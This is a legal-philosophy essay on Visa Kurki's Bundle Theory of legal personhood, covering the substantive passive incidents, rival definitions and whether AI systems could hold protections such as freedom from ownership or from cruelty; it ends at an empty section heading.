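# Kurki's substantive passive incidents of legal personhood and AI systems

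## The Bundle Theory and the view it was meant to replace

A legal person is an entity with the legal status that human beings and corporations typically have. Newborn children and limited companies are legal persons, but dogs are not. Lawyers and philosophers disagree about what the status consists in. In *A Theory of Legal Personhood* (2019), the Finnish legal philosopher Visa Kurki argues that it consists in holding a large bundle of legal positions, which Kurki calls incidents. Some incidents, such as the power to enter a contract oneself, require the ability to act. Others belong to infants as much as to adults, and these include four that Kurki calls *substantive passive incidents*: protection of life, liberty and bodily integrity; the capacity to be the beneficiary of special rights, meaning rights that arise from a particular transaction or relationship, such as a contract; the capacity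 to own property; and the status of not being ownable. A common shorthand mentions only the first of these, which matters because a being that nobody may kill or injure could still be somebody's property.

The theory grew out of Kurki's work on animals. In an interview that the Lauterpacht Centre for International Law published as *Dr Visa AJ Kurki*, Kurki recalls writing a master's thesis on the legal rights of animals and finding that almost all of the literature took it as an axiom that animals have no legal rights because they are not legal persons. The longer Kurki thought about this axiom, the less sense it made. The reason depends on what lawyers mean by a right.

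### Claim-rights, and two theories of who holds them

People use the word "right" loosely, as the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld pointed out in the 1910s. Kurki (2023) illustrates this in *Legal Personhood* with the example of a woman looking at a garden. Jane may look at her neighbour's garden from her house, and most people would say she has a right to. But the neighbour may put up a tall fence and block the view, so Jane has only a permission. A *claim-right* is stronger because it corresponds to a duty that someone else owes to the right-holder.

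Suppose Maria owes Ali money. Everyone agrees that Ali holds a claim-right against her, but there are two explanations of why. According to the *will theory*, he holds the right because he controls her duty and can either demand payment or waive the debt. According to the *interest theory*, he holds it because her duty serves his interests, since getting money is normally good for a person.

The choice of theory makes no difference when both parties are adults. It matters if, for example, a baby inherits the debt owed to Ali. The payment would still benefit the baby, so an interest theorist would say that the baby holds a right. A strict will theorist has to conclude that it holds none, because a baby cannot demand or waive anything. Sentient animals raise the same problem, since they have an interest in not suffering but cannot release a human being from a duty. Kurki prefers the interest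 theory.

### The Orthodox View

Until recently nearly all jurists defined legal persons by reference to rights and duties. Kurki calls this family of definitions the Orthodox View. The main versions are:

- **Rights-or-Duties View:** a legal person is anything that holds at least one legal right or bears at least one legal duty.
- **Rights-and-Duties View:** a legal person must have both.
- **Capacity-for-Rights View:** a legal person is anything that the legal system treats as a potential holder of rights or bearer of duties.
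- **Legal-Persons-as-Rights-and-Duties View:** the legal person simply *is* a set of rights and duties, and the human being to whom lawyers attribute them is something else. The Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen held this view most strictly.

In the review *Shaving Ockham*, Fasel (2021) counts a fifth version in the book: a legal person is anything that has the legal capacity to take part in legal relations.

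The choice between versions can decide a case. In 2014 a New York court relied on the Rights-and-Duties View when it refused to extend legal rights to a chimpanzee because chimpanzees cannot bear legal duties. Applied consistently, that view would also exclude infants from legal personhood, which no court wants. Montes Franceschini (2022), in *Traditional Conceptions of the Legal Person and Nonhuman Animals*, notes that judges commonly use four traditional concepts of the legal person, sometimes in the same ruling.

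In the Capacity-for-Rights View, "capacity" means a status that the law confers, regardless of the being's abilities. An infant has this status, but an enslaved adult in the United States before the Civil War lacked it and so could not make a contract that a court would enforce.

Each version makes legal personhood fairly uninformative. On the Rights-or-Duties View, for instance, if we learn that something is a legal person, we learn that it holds some right or duty, but almost nothing about how the law treats it. The versions also tend to classify everything that is not a person as a thing. Lawyers often credit this division to the Roman jurist Gaius, but Kurki, in *Animals, Slaves, and Corporations* (2017), doubts that it came from him, since Gaius discussed slaves as persons as well as things. The German jurist Hermann Vultejus, building on the Renaissance humanist Hugues Doneau, seems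 to have been the first to claim that slaves were not persons at all. Kant and Hegel made the division central to their philosophies, and John Austin later brought it into English legal thought. If that history is right, the sharp line between persons and things is a product of modern scholarship, and a theorist can reject it without rejecting the foundations of Western law.

### The discrepancy argument

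Kurki's main argument against the Orthodox View runs as follows.

1. If someone owes a duty that serves a being's interests, that being holds a claim-right. (This is the interest theory.)
2. Animal welfare law forbids people to inflict unnecessary suffering on many animals, so those animals hold claim-rights. Slaves in the antebellum United States had similar protections. They could also appeal against criminal convictions, which counts as a right even on the will theory.
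3. Lawyers nonetheless class animals as nonpersons, and say the same of slaves.
4. So holding a legal right cannot be what makes something a legal person.

Step 3 relies on what Kurki calls extensional beliefs, which are settled judgements about who is and is not a legal person. Kurki treats them as the data that a definition has to fit. According to these beliefs, corporations and born, living, sentient human beings are legal persons, while animals, foetuses and slaves are not.

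The Orthodox View faces problems under either theory of rights. Kurki's earlier chapter *Why Things Can Hold Rights* (2017) illustrates this with foetuses and newborns. Most jurists think that a newborn is a legal person and a foetus is not. On the interest theory, a law against certain forms of abortion gives the foetus rights, so the Orthodox View makes it a legal person. On the will theory, the newborn has no rights, so the Orthodox View implies that it is not a legal person.

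The same argument applies to machines. In *The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences*, the book's chapter on AI, Kurki (2019) imagines a society that comes to believe its humanoid household robots feel pain. The legislature passes a Robot Welfare Act, which prohibits some particularly gratuitous acts of cruelty. If the robots matter for their own sake, they now hold legal rights. On the Rights-or-Duties View, this makes them legal persons, even though their owners can still sell them. Kurki doubts this conclusion for the reason already given about animals.

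Strictly, the argument proves only that the Orthodox View, the modern theories of rights, and the extensional beliefs cannot all be correct. One of them must be rejected, but the argument does not determine which. Kurki rejects the Orthodox View's definition. As *Gradient Legal Personhood for AI Systems* (2022) reconstructs his reasoning, the extensional beliefs would be nearly impossible to change, and changing them would explain little anyway.

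In *Animals, slaves, and beyond*, Aalto-Heinilä and Karhu (2021) argue that the choice of extensional beliefs is less value-neutral than Kurki claims, and that a theorist need not treat a grossly immoral belief as a fixed point just because many people once held it. They seem right about slavery. But Kurki's argument doesn't need that example, because the law in most places still classifies animals as nonpersons.

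Their other objection is more fundamental. They hold that only someone who has already accepted contestable values and contestable readings of the law will see a gap between right-holders and legal persons. For example, Fasel notes that continental European lawyers do not commonly describe animal welfare duties as rights of the animals. And the philosopher Joseph Raz, whom Kurki counts among the interest theorists, denies that animals can hold rights because he thinks they lack ultimate value (roughly, that they do not matter for their own sake). A follower of Raz can accept the interest theory, class animals as nonpersons and keep the Orthodox View, at least for animals. So step 2 contains an ethical premise, though one that most people who think cruelty wrongs the animal will grant. Aalto-Heinilä and Karhu add that their criticisms do not reduce the value of Kurki's analysis of the incidents.

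Kurki has a further argument against the Capacity-for-Rights View that does not depend on animals. The idea of a general capacity for rights comes from private law, where it makes sense because the law first enables someone to own property and enter contracts, and her particular rights then depend on what she and others do. But in criminal law, the legislature can protect someone against murder simply by making it a crime to kill her, without first declaring that she "can hold rights within criminal law". Solveig, a hypothetical woman, can own property and enter contracts, but anyone may hit or kill her without consequence. She has the capacity for rights, yet it would be strange to call her a legal person. Kurki concludes that legal personhood consists partly in capacities for rights and duties and partly in actually holding certain rights and duties.

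### Personhood as a bundle

The Bundle Theory models legal personhood on ownership. Many lawyers explain ownership as a bundle of entitlements, typically to use a thing, keep others away from it, sell it, take the income from it and leave it to heirs. Few owners have all of these. A landlord who has let a flat still owns it, even though he cannot walk in and sleep there. No single entitlement makes someone an owner, but a person who has lost nearly all of them is no longer one.

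Kurki thinks that legal personhood works in much the same way. It is a *cluster property*, which *Gradient Legal Personhood for AI Systems* defines as one that depends on a weighted list of criteria, none of them necessary or sufficient alone. Human beings and corporations hold all or nearly all of the incidents. Other entities may hold a few, and then the right answer to "is it a legal person?" may be "for some purposes". These are the incidents, in their groups:

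| Group | Incidents | What the group does |
|---|---|---|
| Substantive passive incidents | Fundamental protections of life, liberty and the body; capacity to benefit from special rights; capacity for owning property; status of not being ownable | Settles what other people and the state owe to the person in the first place |
| Remedy incidents (also passive) | Standing before courts and other authorities; victim status in criminal law; capacity to undergo legal harms | Settles what the person, or a representative, can do when someone violates the substantive incidents |
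| Legal competences (active) | Capacity to administer the other incidents without a representative, for example by entering contracts | Lets the person run their own legal affairs |
| Legal responsibility (active; Kurki's term is "onerous legal personhood") | Responsibility in criminal law, tort law and other contexts | Makes the person answerable for what they do |

Kurki uses an infant called Mari to explain the passive groups of incidents. A guardian can make a contract in Mari's name, and Mari can own a house that she will not be able to sell for many years. If someone injures her, her representative can sue for compensation, and in a serious case she has the status of a crime victim. Mari does nothing herself in these examples. An adult holds the same incidents and normally the active ones too.

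The Bundle Theory accounts for cases that are hard to explain under the Orthodox View. American slaves were nonpersons for most purposes, yet courts held them criminally liable. In Kurki's terms, they bore responsibility but had almost none of the other incidents of legal personhood. Married women, whose legal status English common law once largely merged into their husbands', gained incidents gradually, so we don't need to name the day on which they became persons. Kurki also redefines a legal thing as something that people can own, which means an entity can be neither a person nor a thing, or it can be both. Medieval outlaws were neither, because they lost their rights but nobody could own them. A corporation is both, because it is a thing to its shareholders and a person to its customers.

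Kurki admits that the Orthodox View is easier to explain than the Bundle Theory and draws a clearer line. Under the Bundle Theory, nobody can say how many incidents are enough. Fasel also asks why there should be one bundle at all, since "person" may mean one thing in contract law and another in habeas corpus (the procedure for challenging unlawful detention), with no feature common to both. Kurki answers that the incidents are functionally interconnected in Western legal systems. The infant's case gives this some support, since a capacity to own property would be of little use to Mari if no one could sue on her behalf to protect it. Fasel replies that Kurki never says what the shared function is. He also proposes a simpler rival definition, on which a legal person is a holder of *fundamental* rights. That definition is best judged alongside the content of the fundamental protections.

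### Legal subjects and legal persons

On Kurki's view, holding one right does not make an animal a legal person, but it does make the animal a *legal subject*, an idea that owes something to the Polish legal theorist Tomasz Pietrzykowski. The 2019 book used "legal subjecthood" for a status within one field of law. In *Legal Personhood*, Kurki also applies the term without qualification to every entity that holds rights or duties in a legal system. Animals are therefore already legal subjects wherever welfare laws give them rights, and the robots under the Robot Welfare Act would be too.

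The term can still be used more narrowly, for a particular field of law. An infant is a passive subject of contract law because she can be party to a contract. An adult is also an active subject because she can decide which contracts to make. A dog is neither a passive nor an active subject. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an American advocacy group, sought habeas corpus for a chimpanzee named Tommy. Kurki thought a victory would have made Tommy a subject of habeas corpus, but not a legal person without qualification.

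This is a partial concession to the Orthodox View, which survives as an account of legal subjects. But many civil-law countries treat "legal subject" and "legal person" as synonyms, and Fasel objects that Kurki is asking their lawyers to change a long-standing habit.

### Four questions

Kurki separates four questions that debates about animals, rivers and AI systems tend to conflate: what it means to be a legal person, which entities are legal persons, which can be, and which should be. The Bundle Theory mostly addresses what it means to be a legal person and which entities can be one.

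Existing law determines which entities *are* legal persons, and Western legal systems largely agree that these are born human beings and artificial persons such as companies and states. Which entities *can* be legal persons is more contentious. Many writers think that a legislature can confer the status on anything it likes. Kurki objects with the example of a particular sip of coffee, taken one afternoon in June 2022. A parliament could pass an act declaring that sip a legal person, but it is hard to see what the act would mean. There must therefore be some limits, and Kurki restricts legal personhood mainly to sentient beings and group agents such as corporations, with AI systems as a possible third case.

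Kurki mostly does not address which entities *should* be legal persons. He opens the chapter on AI by declining to take part directly in the debate over whether AIs should be legal persons, and instead offers a structure for that debate. Someone who believes a sentient AI system deserves legal protection can therefore use the theory to work out which protections to ask for, but will have to find the moral argument elsewhere.

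## The four substantive passive incidents

Kurki identifies the passive incidents by asking what Western legal systems typically give to an infant and withhold from an animal. Neither the infant Mari nor a dog can sign a contract or instruct a lawyer, but the law treats them very differently, even in a country with an animal welfare statute.

*Fundamental protections* concern life, liberty and bodily integrity. Anyone who kills or hits Mari commits a crime. The dog has some protection too, since Kurki's analysis of Finnish criminal law lists human beings, artificial persons, foetuses and animals as the entities whose interests it protects. But Mari's protection is stronger. In many countries a vet may put down a healthy dog at its owner's request, while no guardian could make such a request for Mari.

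Mari also has the *capacity to be the beneficiary of special rights*. If her guardian signs her up with a nursery, the nursery owes its services to her, and the guardian carries out any duties the contract imposes on her. A kennel that agrees to feed the dog, however, owes that duty to the owner. Kurki mentions one arguable exception, the pet trust, in which someone sets money aside for an animal's care.

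The *capacity to own property* is a legal status in the same way. Mari would have it even if she owned nothing, whereas a dog cannot own anything, even its collar. The law can grant this capacity in part. Under the old English rules on marriage, a husband took permanent possession of his wife's moveable goods and collected the rents from her land, but he needed her consent to dispose of the land.

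Finally, *insusceptibility to being owned* means that nobody can hold property rights in Mari. Her parents may decide where she lives, but they can't sell her or leave her to someone in a will. If they tried, the buyer or heir would acquire nothing. Hohfeld would call this an immunity, because other people lack the legal power to make her someone's property. Whoever has this incident is not a legal thing in Kurki's sense. The incident is separate from the capacity to own property. Kurki notes that slaves in ancient Rome could own property with their master's permission and still belong to him.

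### Why none of the four requires agency

An infant can hold all four incidents because they depend on what other people must or cannot do. If Mari, an infant, has a right that her neighbour not hit her, the neighbour has to comply. The law gives her the capacities to own property and hold special rights, and her guardian can use them for her. Her immunity from ownership needs no action from anyone.

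The New York court that refused to extend rights to a chimpanzee in 2014 assumed that a right-holder must also be able to bear duties. The legal scholar Saskia Stucki, in *Towards a Theory of Legal Animal Rights* (2020), distinguishes two ideas that the court conflated. Rights and duties are *correlative* in that if Mari has a claim-right against her neighbour, the neighbour owes her a duty. They would be *reciprocal* only if Mari also had to be capable of owing duties, which Hohfeld's analysis doesn't imply. Some philosophers defend reciprocity by treating rights as terms of a social contract among those who can keep it. But existing law doesn't require reciprocity, since infants everywhere hold rights without bearing duties.

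A will theorist may still refuse to call Mari's protections rights, because she cannot waive them. Kurki invites such a theorist to pick another word, which would leave the protections themselves unchanged.

### Enforcing them

If someone breaks Mari's arm, the substantive incidents make this a wrong against her. Her capacity to undergo legal harms makes the injury count as a legal harm to her, and standing lets her representative sue over it. She may also have the status of a crime victim, whom Nordic lawyers call "the one who owns the case". Kurki notes that in a homicide this status usually passes to certain relatives.

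If someone breaks a dog's leg, the state may prosecute for cruelty and the owner may sue for damage to his property, but usually nobody can sue on the dog's behalf. Stucki calls the result an enforcement gap, because the authorities often fail to apply welfare law and the animals' advocates have no standing to make them apply it.

Standing allows someone to enforce whatever protections animals have, but it doesn't improve those protections, so it isn't the main thing animals lack. A lawyer with standing to represent a pig could insist that the slaughterhouse stun it first, as EU law requires, but could not stop the slaughter. Rights can also exist without a remedy, since, as Stucki points out, some social and economic human rights are not enforceable in court. Kurki's substantive and remedy incidents should therefore be kept apart, because a legislature could grant either group without the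 other, and the beneficiary would be poorly protected in both cases.

### How much the fundamental protections weigh

The case of Solveig, who can own property and make contracts but whom anyone may legally kill, suggests that fundamental protections weigh more than the other incidents. If Mari lost only her capacity to own property, she would still look like a person, though one whom the law treats badly in one respect.

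This may be partly because Solveig's other incidents are worth little without this one. If she lacked it, someone who owes her money could lawfully beat her until she cancels the debt, or kill her before it falls due. According to Fasel, Kurki's 2019 book even suggests that fundamental rights would be "central" to the legal personhood of animals.

Fundamental protections can't be equally central for every kind of legal person. A limited company has no body to injure, and shareholders who wind it up do not commit homicide. Solveig's case therefore supports a narrower conclusion, that these protections matter most for beings that others can hurt or kill. If a robot can suffer, its position is closer to Solveig's than to a company's.

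### The Robot Welfare Act

Kurki's imaginary Robot Welfare Act, which bans gratuitous cruelty to household robots, puts them in roughly the same legal position as dogs. If the robots are of ultimate value, the Act gives them claim-rights but almost none of the four incidents. Owners can still scrap their robots if they do so without the cruelty the Act bans.

In *The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences*, Kurki also writes that the robots would likely become legal persons if nobody could own them any more and they received wide-ranging fundamental protections. His example is a rule that classifies an attempt to shut a robot down as attempted homicide.

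This test mentions two of the four substantive incidents. Kurki doesn't say whether either would be enough alone, and he says only that both together would "likely" be enough. For AI systems that matter for their own sake, he considers fundamental protections especially important, but adds that many other incidents, perhaps all, are relevant. A robot with only the two incidents in the test could not inherit money or hold a claim to wages. Without the remedy incidents, it would also depend on a public prosecutor to act if someone attacked it.

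Stucki's work on animals helps show how much the Act differs from the homicide rule. Stucki sorts legal rights by how basic an interest they protect and how easily other considerations override them. A *fundamental right* protects a basic interest and is hard to override. A *simple right* protects a less basic interest, is easier to override, or both.

Some simple rights protect only secondary interests. Swiss law, for example, regulates how farmers may kill chicks and forbids stacking the chicks on top of one another. Such a right may be very strong, even absolute, but it presupposes the killing. Other simple rights protect basic interests, but only weakly. Stucki derives a right to life from the German Animal Welfare Act, but still classes it as simple because human interests in food, fashion, profit or recreation so regularly outweigh such rights. These weak rights could become fundamental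 without any change in wording if courts demanded much better reasons for overriding them. Courts would have to ask whether the harm served a legitimate aim, whether it was suitable and necessary for that aim, and whether the gain was proportionate to the harm.

Kurki accepts the distinction and agrees that the protections animals now have are only simple rights. The robots' rights under the Act would be simple too. Freedom from pain is a basic interest, but a ban on *gratuitous* cruelty applies only where the owner has no real purpose to weigh against it. The homicide rule would be much closer to a fundamental right, because the law accepts very few excuses for killing.

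Stucki's analysis also casts doubt on whether the Act gives the robots rights. A law can require people to treat something well without making them owe that treatment *to* it. If the legislature wanted only to spare onlookers' feelings or keep owners from growing callous, the robots would benefit incidentally, and on Stucki's criterion they would hold no rights. Even when a statute does aim to protect animals for their own sake, Stucki thinks that unwritten rights remain mostly theoretical until a court recognises them. Few courts have done so, and the robots might wait a long time for such a ruling.

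### Fasel's simpler definition

Fasel proposes that legal personhood consists in fundamental rights alone, a definition he calls the Fundamental Rights View. He roughly defines these rights as a complex set of legal protections for the holder's basic interests. Competing interests cannot easily override these protections, and the holder or a representative has standing to enforce them in court. His definition therefore includes standing, which Kurki treats as a separate incident.

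Fasel draws the view from two American animal rights lawyers, Steven Wise and Gary Francione. Kurki had classed both as supporters of the Orthodox View. Fasel considers this uncharitable, since both acknowledged that welfare laws could be said to give animals thin rights. They wanted stronger rights for animals, which Wise called "dignity rights" and Francione called "respect-based rights".

The Fundamental Rights View fits the settled judgements that Kurki uses as data. Human beings hold fundamental rights, while animals and foetuses generally do not. Slaves lacked them. Adults and young children can hold different ones, and in many countries companies hold some, such as the right to property. The view also gives the same answer as Kurki about the Robot Welfare Act, because the robots' rights are too weak to count as fundamental. Because the view does this without a table of incidents, Fasel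 concludes that there is little need for Kurki's more complicated theory. He notes that Kurki conceded in the 2019 book that a thicker conception of rights matches the settled judgements much better.

Fasel suspects, but does not claim to have proved, that the view holds for at least some kinds of legal personhood in public law. He allows that private law may work with the Orthodox View instead. A Swiss case from 2020 gives him some support. Citizens had proposed an initiative to give fundamental rights to nonhuman primates, and the Federal Supreme Court had to decide whether this conflicted with the Civil Code's definition of legal persons. The court found that the definition does not apply in every field of Swiss law.

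In *Legal Personhood*, Kurki mentions Fasel's proposal while discussing the weaknesses of the Bundle Theory. He describes it as a new formulation of the Orthodox View that answers some criticisms and stays simple, but he doesn't argue against it there. Kurki's compromise is to keep the Orthodox View as an account of legal subjects. This doesn't really meet the objection, because Fasel's view doesn't count every right-holder as a legal person and so competes with the Bundle Theory as an account of legal persons.

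Companies are a better counterexample to Fasel's definition. Kurki says, as a broad generalisation, that European corporations are typically not subjects of fundamental rights law, yet nobody doubts that they are legal persons. Fasel can answer that the right to property is enough for legal personhood. But Solveig can own property too. If the law protects her house as firmly as a company's warehouse, she also holds a fundamental right, and Fasel would have to call her a legal person even though anyone may legally kill her. He could avoid this by specifying which or how many fundamental rights a being needs, and by requiring less of companies than of human beings, but his definition would then start to resemble a bundle theory.

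### A robot that nobody may destroy but somebody owns

The two theories give different results if the legislature meets only part of Kurki's test. Suppose it makes destroying a household robot a grave crime, with as few excuses as the law allows for homicide, and appoints guardians who can go to court for the robots. It doesn't change the law of ownership, so the owner may still sell the robot or hire it out, and he keeps whatever it earns. Neither Kurki nor Fasel discusses this case, so the conclusions below are inferred from their definitions.

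On the Fundamental Rights View, the robot appears to be a legal person because its interest in continued existence is basic, the protection is hard to override, and a guardian can enforce it. The robot is also property, but this need not be a problem for Fasel, who cites Francione's remark that the law regarded slaves as both persons and property. A defender of the view might object that liberty is also a fundamental right, and that a robot under an owner's command has none. This objection again raises the question of how many fundamental rights are enough for legal personhood.

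On the Bundle Theory, the robot has part of the first incident and the remedies that go with it, but none of the other three. Kurki allows that something can be both a person and a thing, each to a limited extent, and this seems the right description here. The robot is a legal person for the purposes of homicide law and a thing when its owner puts it up for sale. Kurki's theory gives no plain yes or no, which is a real drawback if a judge needs one. But answering "yes" would hide a good deal from anyone who cares about the robot, since a new owner could still buy it and work it twice as hard.

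Ownership may also weaken the robot's existing protection. Stucki observes that in conflicts between people and animals, the human side can usually invoke strong rights, often including property rights, while the animal has at most a simple right. The robot would be in the same position in any dispute that the new homicide rule did not cover. If the owner wanted to move it, isolate it or work it continuously, he would rely on his property right, and the guardian could invoke only the Robot Welfare Act's ban on gratuitous cruelty.

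## Which AI systems could hold these incidents

Kurki thinks that an AI system could hold the passive incidents in its own right if it had *ultimate value*, meaning that it mattered for its own sake and not only for what it does for others. *The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences* spends only about a page on the argument, because Kurki considers the moral debate complex but its legal implications simple. Spelled out, the argument has four steps:

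1. Passive legal personhood works through claim-rights.
2. People can owe duties *to* a being of ultimate value, so it can hold claim-rights. A duty not to damage a painting, by contrast, only concerns the painting.
3. Suppose that some AI system has ultimate value.
4. Then it can hold claim-rights, and so it can be a passive legal person.

Such a system could even be a purely passive person, like an infant or someone in a coma. Kurki also thinks ultimate value is normally a precondition for holding claim-rights. He treats human collectivities, such as companies with many members, as a special case because they are shared projects of human beings, and he makes a further exception for some AI systems. Idols and bodies of water lack ultimate value, so he denies that they are legal persons, even if a legislature or court declares that they are. In *Legal Personhood*, Kurki adds that a legal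 person must have interests, meaning that things can be good or bad for it.

Insusceptibility to being owned, one of the four substantive incidents, seems to require neither interests nor ultimate value. It is an immunity, and a legislature can create it by abolishing ownership of a certain kind of object. For example, a legislature could decree that nobody may own a particular AI model, even if nothing could be good or bad for the model. Kurki doesn't draw this conclusion, but it follows from his view that an entity can be neither a person nor a thing.

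Kurki's argument is conditional and concerns only what the law *can* do. On his view, a dog holds a few claim-rights and could be a passive legal person, but Western legal systems don't make it one. He also doesn't claim that any AI system has ultimate value. He notes that the computer scientist Joanna Bryson argues that people should treat robots as slaves, while other writers expect that we will one day owe duties to some robots, but he doesn't settle the question.

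A system's abilities matter much less for passive personhood than for active personhood. Kurki thinks business partners can meaningfully contract with an AI if they can rely on it to adjust its behaviour to a contract it has signed, whether or not it experiences anything. But Mari holds every passive incident even though she can't negotiate at all. An AI that suffers might have ultimate value that a much more complex AI lacks, even if the complex one negotiates better than any lawyer.

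### Holding rights as an administrator

Kurki makes an exception that lets an AI system without ultimate value hold claim-rights as the administrator of a *legal platform*, a named and integrated set of legal positions such as a company's assets and debts.

Kurki's example is a foundation that exists to preserve an old manuscript. None of its board members cares about the manuscript, but while carrying out her tasks, each has an interest, as an administrator, in nobody interfering with her work. She passes this interest on to her successor along with the job. If a single AI does all the foundation's work, it takes over the administrator's interests, though it has no personal ones. These interests can ground claim-rights because a human once thought the manuscript worth preserving. If the foundation replaces its AI every five years with a better one, the old AI loses its claim-rights when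 the new one takes over.

So these rights do not protect the system itself. When a court replaces Mari's guardian, Mari keeps her house and her right not to be hit. The foundation's AI is like the guardian, not like Mari. Once the foundation has replaced an AI, deleting it wrongs nobody. Deleting the current AI is wrong only because the foundation's work suffers, and there would be little to complain about if a backup took over within a second.

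The exception can extend far in commerce, though. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that the founder of an American limited liability company could put an AI in charge of it and then withdraw, leaving the company with no owner. Kurki doesn't vouch for the legal details, but he imagines an unpopular property tycoon who uses this method to create AI Inc., whose purpose is to promote business in a district where he owns land. If Elisabeth contracts to pay AI Inc. $5,000, she owes the money to AI Inc. and not to the tycoon. Kurki accepts that this AI would be a legal person. He does not accept this for an AI that runs a bank's subsidiary, because the bank can end the arrangement at any time. That AI resembles a Roman slave trading with a fund that his master could take back, and the subsidiary is best understood as an extension of the bank's own legal personhood.

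Kurki then supposes that a programming error makes AI Inc. pursue a purpose that harms everyone, including its creator. AI Inc. now has no ultimate value and serves no human project. He still treats it as a holder of claim-rights as long as the legal system recognises its contracts, since otherwise Elisabeth would owe her $5,000 to nobody. He adds that a legal system that allowed this would likely be making a moral error. His position looks like a concession to people who think legal practice alone decides what can be a person.

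### Whether the law can make anything a person

Kurki quotes David Gunkel and Jordan Wales, who wrote in 2021 that AI can "unequivocally" be a legal person, because of how law works and regardless of what the AI is. In their view, a head of state, a legislature or a court only has to decide that it is one. Kurki calls this the Anything-Goes View. If they are right, a parliament could make any chatbot a purely passive legal person without anyone having to ask whether it has ultimate value.

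Kurki replies that a legislature may enact any law the constitution allows, but enacting a law doesn't settle how best to explain it. Corporations exist because of legal decisions, yet scholars still argue about whether a corporation is anything more than the human beings involved. A statute that declares a river a legal person may likewise be valid, even if the best explanation of its effect is that something other than the river became the person. New Zealand's Te Awa Tupua Act of 2017 describes the Whanganui River as a living whole with physical and metaphysical elements. Someone who shares the beliefs behind that description can sensibly think the river has interests, but someone with a secular outlook has less reason to.

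The legal theorist Raimo Siltala thinks even a sacred rock could be a legal person. A priest can express the rock's alleged will, so the law only has to appoint a spokesman. Kurki grants that if the priests believe the rock has a will, it makes sense for them to treat it as a person, and a lawyer describing their duties may have to talk as if the rock had a will. An outsider can still point out that it has none and conclude that the arrangement doesn't make the rock a legal person.

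Suppose a parliament appoints a guardian for a chatbot that has no interests. The guardian has to act for the chatbot's good, but nothing is good or bad for it, so in practice she will follow her own preferences or the developer's.

In this case Kurki's reply is convincing, though it matters less in court, since a judge would enforce the statute either way. Kurki himself says that giving a mountain personhood and setting up a legal entity to manage it might work much the same way.

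Legislatures can also deny AI systems legal personhood in advance. *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026) discusses statutes in Idaho and Utah that bar courts, agencies and lawmakers from recognising AI systems, animals or nature as legal persons. In Kurki's terms, these laws determine which entities *are* legal persons in those states, but not which ones could be. On the Rights-or-Duties View, such a ban would seem to rule out giving an AI system even one right. On the Bundle Theory, it still allows a law like the Robot Welfare Act.

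Kurki admits that his criterion is partly ethical. Matthew Kramer, another interest theorist, rejects Raz's view that animals cannot hold rights, and their dispute isn't factual. Similarly, two people who both deny that plants have souls may disagree about whether anyone can wrong a plant. So to decide whether an AI system can be a passive legal person, we would need a view about what makes something matter, even if we had a complete account of how the system works.

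### The evidence on sentience

Kurki doesn't defend such a view for AI systems, but he seems to have sentience in mind. In his Robot Welfare Act example, people believe that the robots feel pain, and he ends the chapter by remarking that many of its questions would need reconsidering if AIs became sentient. In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) distinguish *consciousness* (having any experience at all) from *sentience* (having experiences that feel good or bad). Sentience fits the interest theory well, since pain is normally bad for whoever feels it.

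Researchers have not agreed on a test for either. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong write in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* that we don't know what consciousness is, which entities have it or how to test for it. Cleeremans, Mudrik and Seth (2025) write in *Consciousness science* that understanding its biophysical basis is a substantial challenge for this century's science.

Many researchers nonetheless doubt that current AI systems are conscious. In *Three reasons why AI is not conscious and perhaps never will be*, Seth, Block and Tononi (2026) argue that language models imitate thought and feeling very well, but that evidence from neuroscience suggests intelligence is not enough for subjective experience. If so, a chatbot's fluent talk about its feelings is weak evidence that it has any. Block has been more cautious elsewhere. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar report that he considers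 it unsettled whether consciousness depends on a system's computations, its biological material, or both.

Others disagree about whether engineers could supply what is missing. Galus (2026), in *From Biological Precursors to Artificial Cognition*, holds that language, planning and even a humanoid body are not enough evidence of experience, but proposes an architecture that adds emotion and monitoring of the system's own internal state. Belrose (2026), in *AIs are not people*, thinks no AI could ever be conscious, because people can copy, reset and rerun software, whereas an organism accumulates experiences irreversibly. But it isn't obvious why being copyable should prevent a system from feeling pain while it runs.

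This uncertainty is a problem for Kurki's argument, which does not allow for probabilities. The Robot Welfare Act gives the robots claim-rights only if they have ultimate value. If nobody can find out whether they do, courts could enforce the Act for decades without anyone knowing whether it had created any rights. Jeff Sebo and Robert Long propose extending moral consideration to any being with a non-negligible chance of being conscious, but their principle concerns how people should act, not whether the robots hold claim-rights. Schwitzgebel (2023), in *The Full Rights Dilemma for AI Systems of Debatable Moral Personhood*, explains why acting on a mere chance is hard. Giving full rights to systems that turn out to lack moral personhood could sacrifice real human interests, while denying those rights could gravely wrong actual persons.

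### The right kind of consciousness

In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) distinguish *natural* personhood, which human beings have because they deserve it, from *juristic* personhood, which companies have because it is useful. They think natural personhood requires a unified conscious experience that endures over time and includes strongly positive and negative states, so consciousness alone is not enough. They don't rule out artificial consciousness, but they think the architecture of current neural networks makes it unlikely. They argue that even a conscious frontier system would have the wrong kind of consciousness for natural personhood, and that the swarm-like way such systems now operate makes this problem worse.

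On Kurki's theory, the lack of an enduring self counts heavily against an AI system owning property or having contracts, but hardly at all against its being protected from pain. A dog needn't be a person to hold a claim-right against cruelty. Similarly, if one run of a language model could suffer for a few minutes before it ended for good, and if sentience is enough for ultimate value, that run could hold a claim-right against whoever caused the suffering. Most of the other passive incidents would be useless to it, because it would end before anyone could manage property or make contracts on its behalf.

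Hoel and Aguirre also expect that almost any rights for AI would lead to more, until humans lost power. In *Here on the threshold of an AI "rights monster"*, Hoel (2026) gives voting as an example, arguing that AI voters would soon outnumber human ones because people can copy AI systems. This argument is about what the law should do, so it doesn't contradict Kurki's claim about what the law can do. The incidents are also legally separable, since Mari, an infant, holds all the passive ones but has no vote. Hoel could fairly answer that infants don't campaign for more rights, whereas AI systems might.

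He also warns that an AI in charge of a company would inherit the company's rights, and mentions proposals in Delaware for companies run by AI. Kurki's distinction between the bank's subsidiary and AI Inc. helps in assessing these proposals. An AI that runs a company for an owner who can dissolve it does not become a legal person, so the question for any such proposal is whether a human being or an ordinary firm keeps that power.

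Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, dispute the assumption that giving AI systems rights means losing control of them. They argue that even if some future systems were natural persons, American law could still require a switch that suspends them reversibly and stores their state.

### Personhood without sentience

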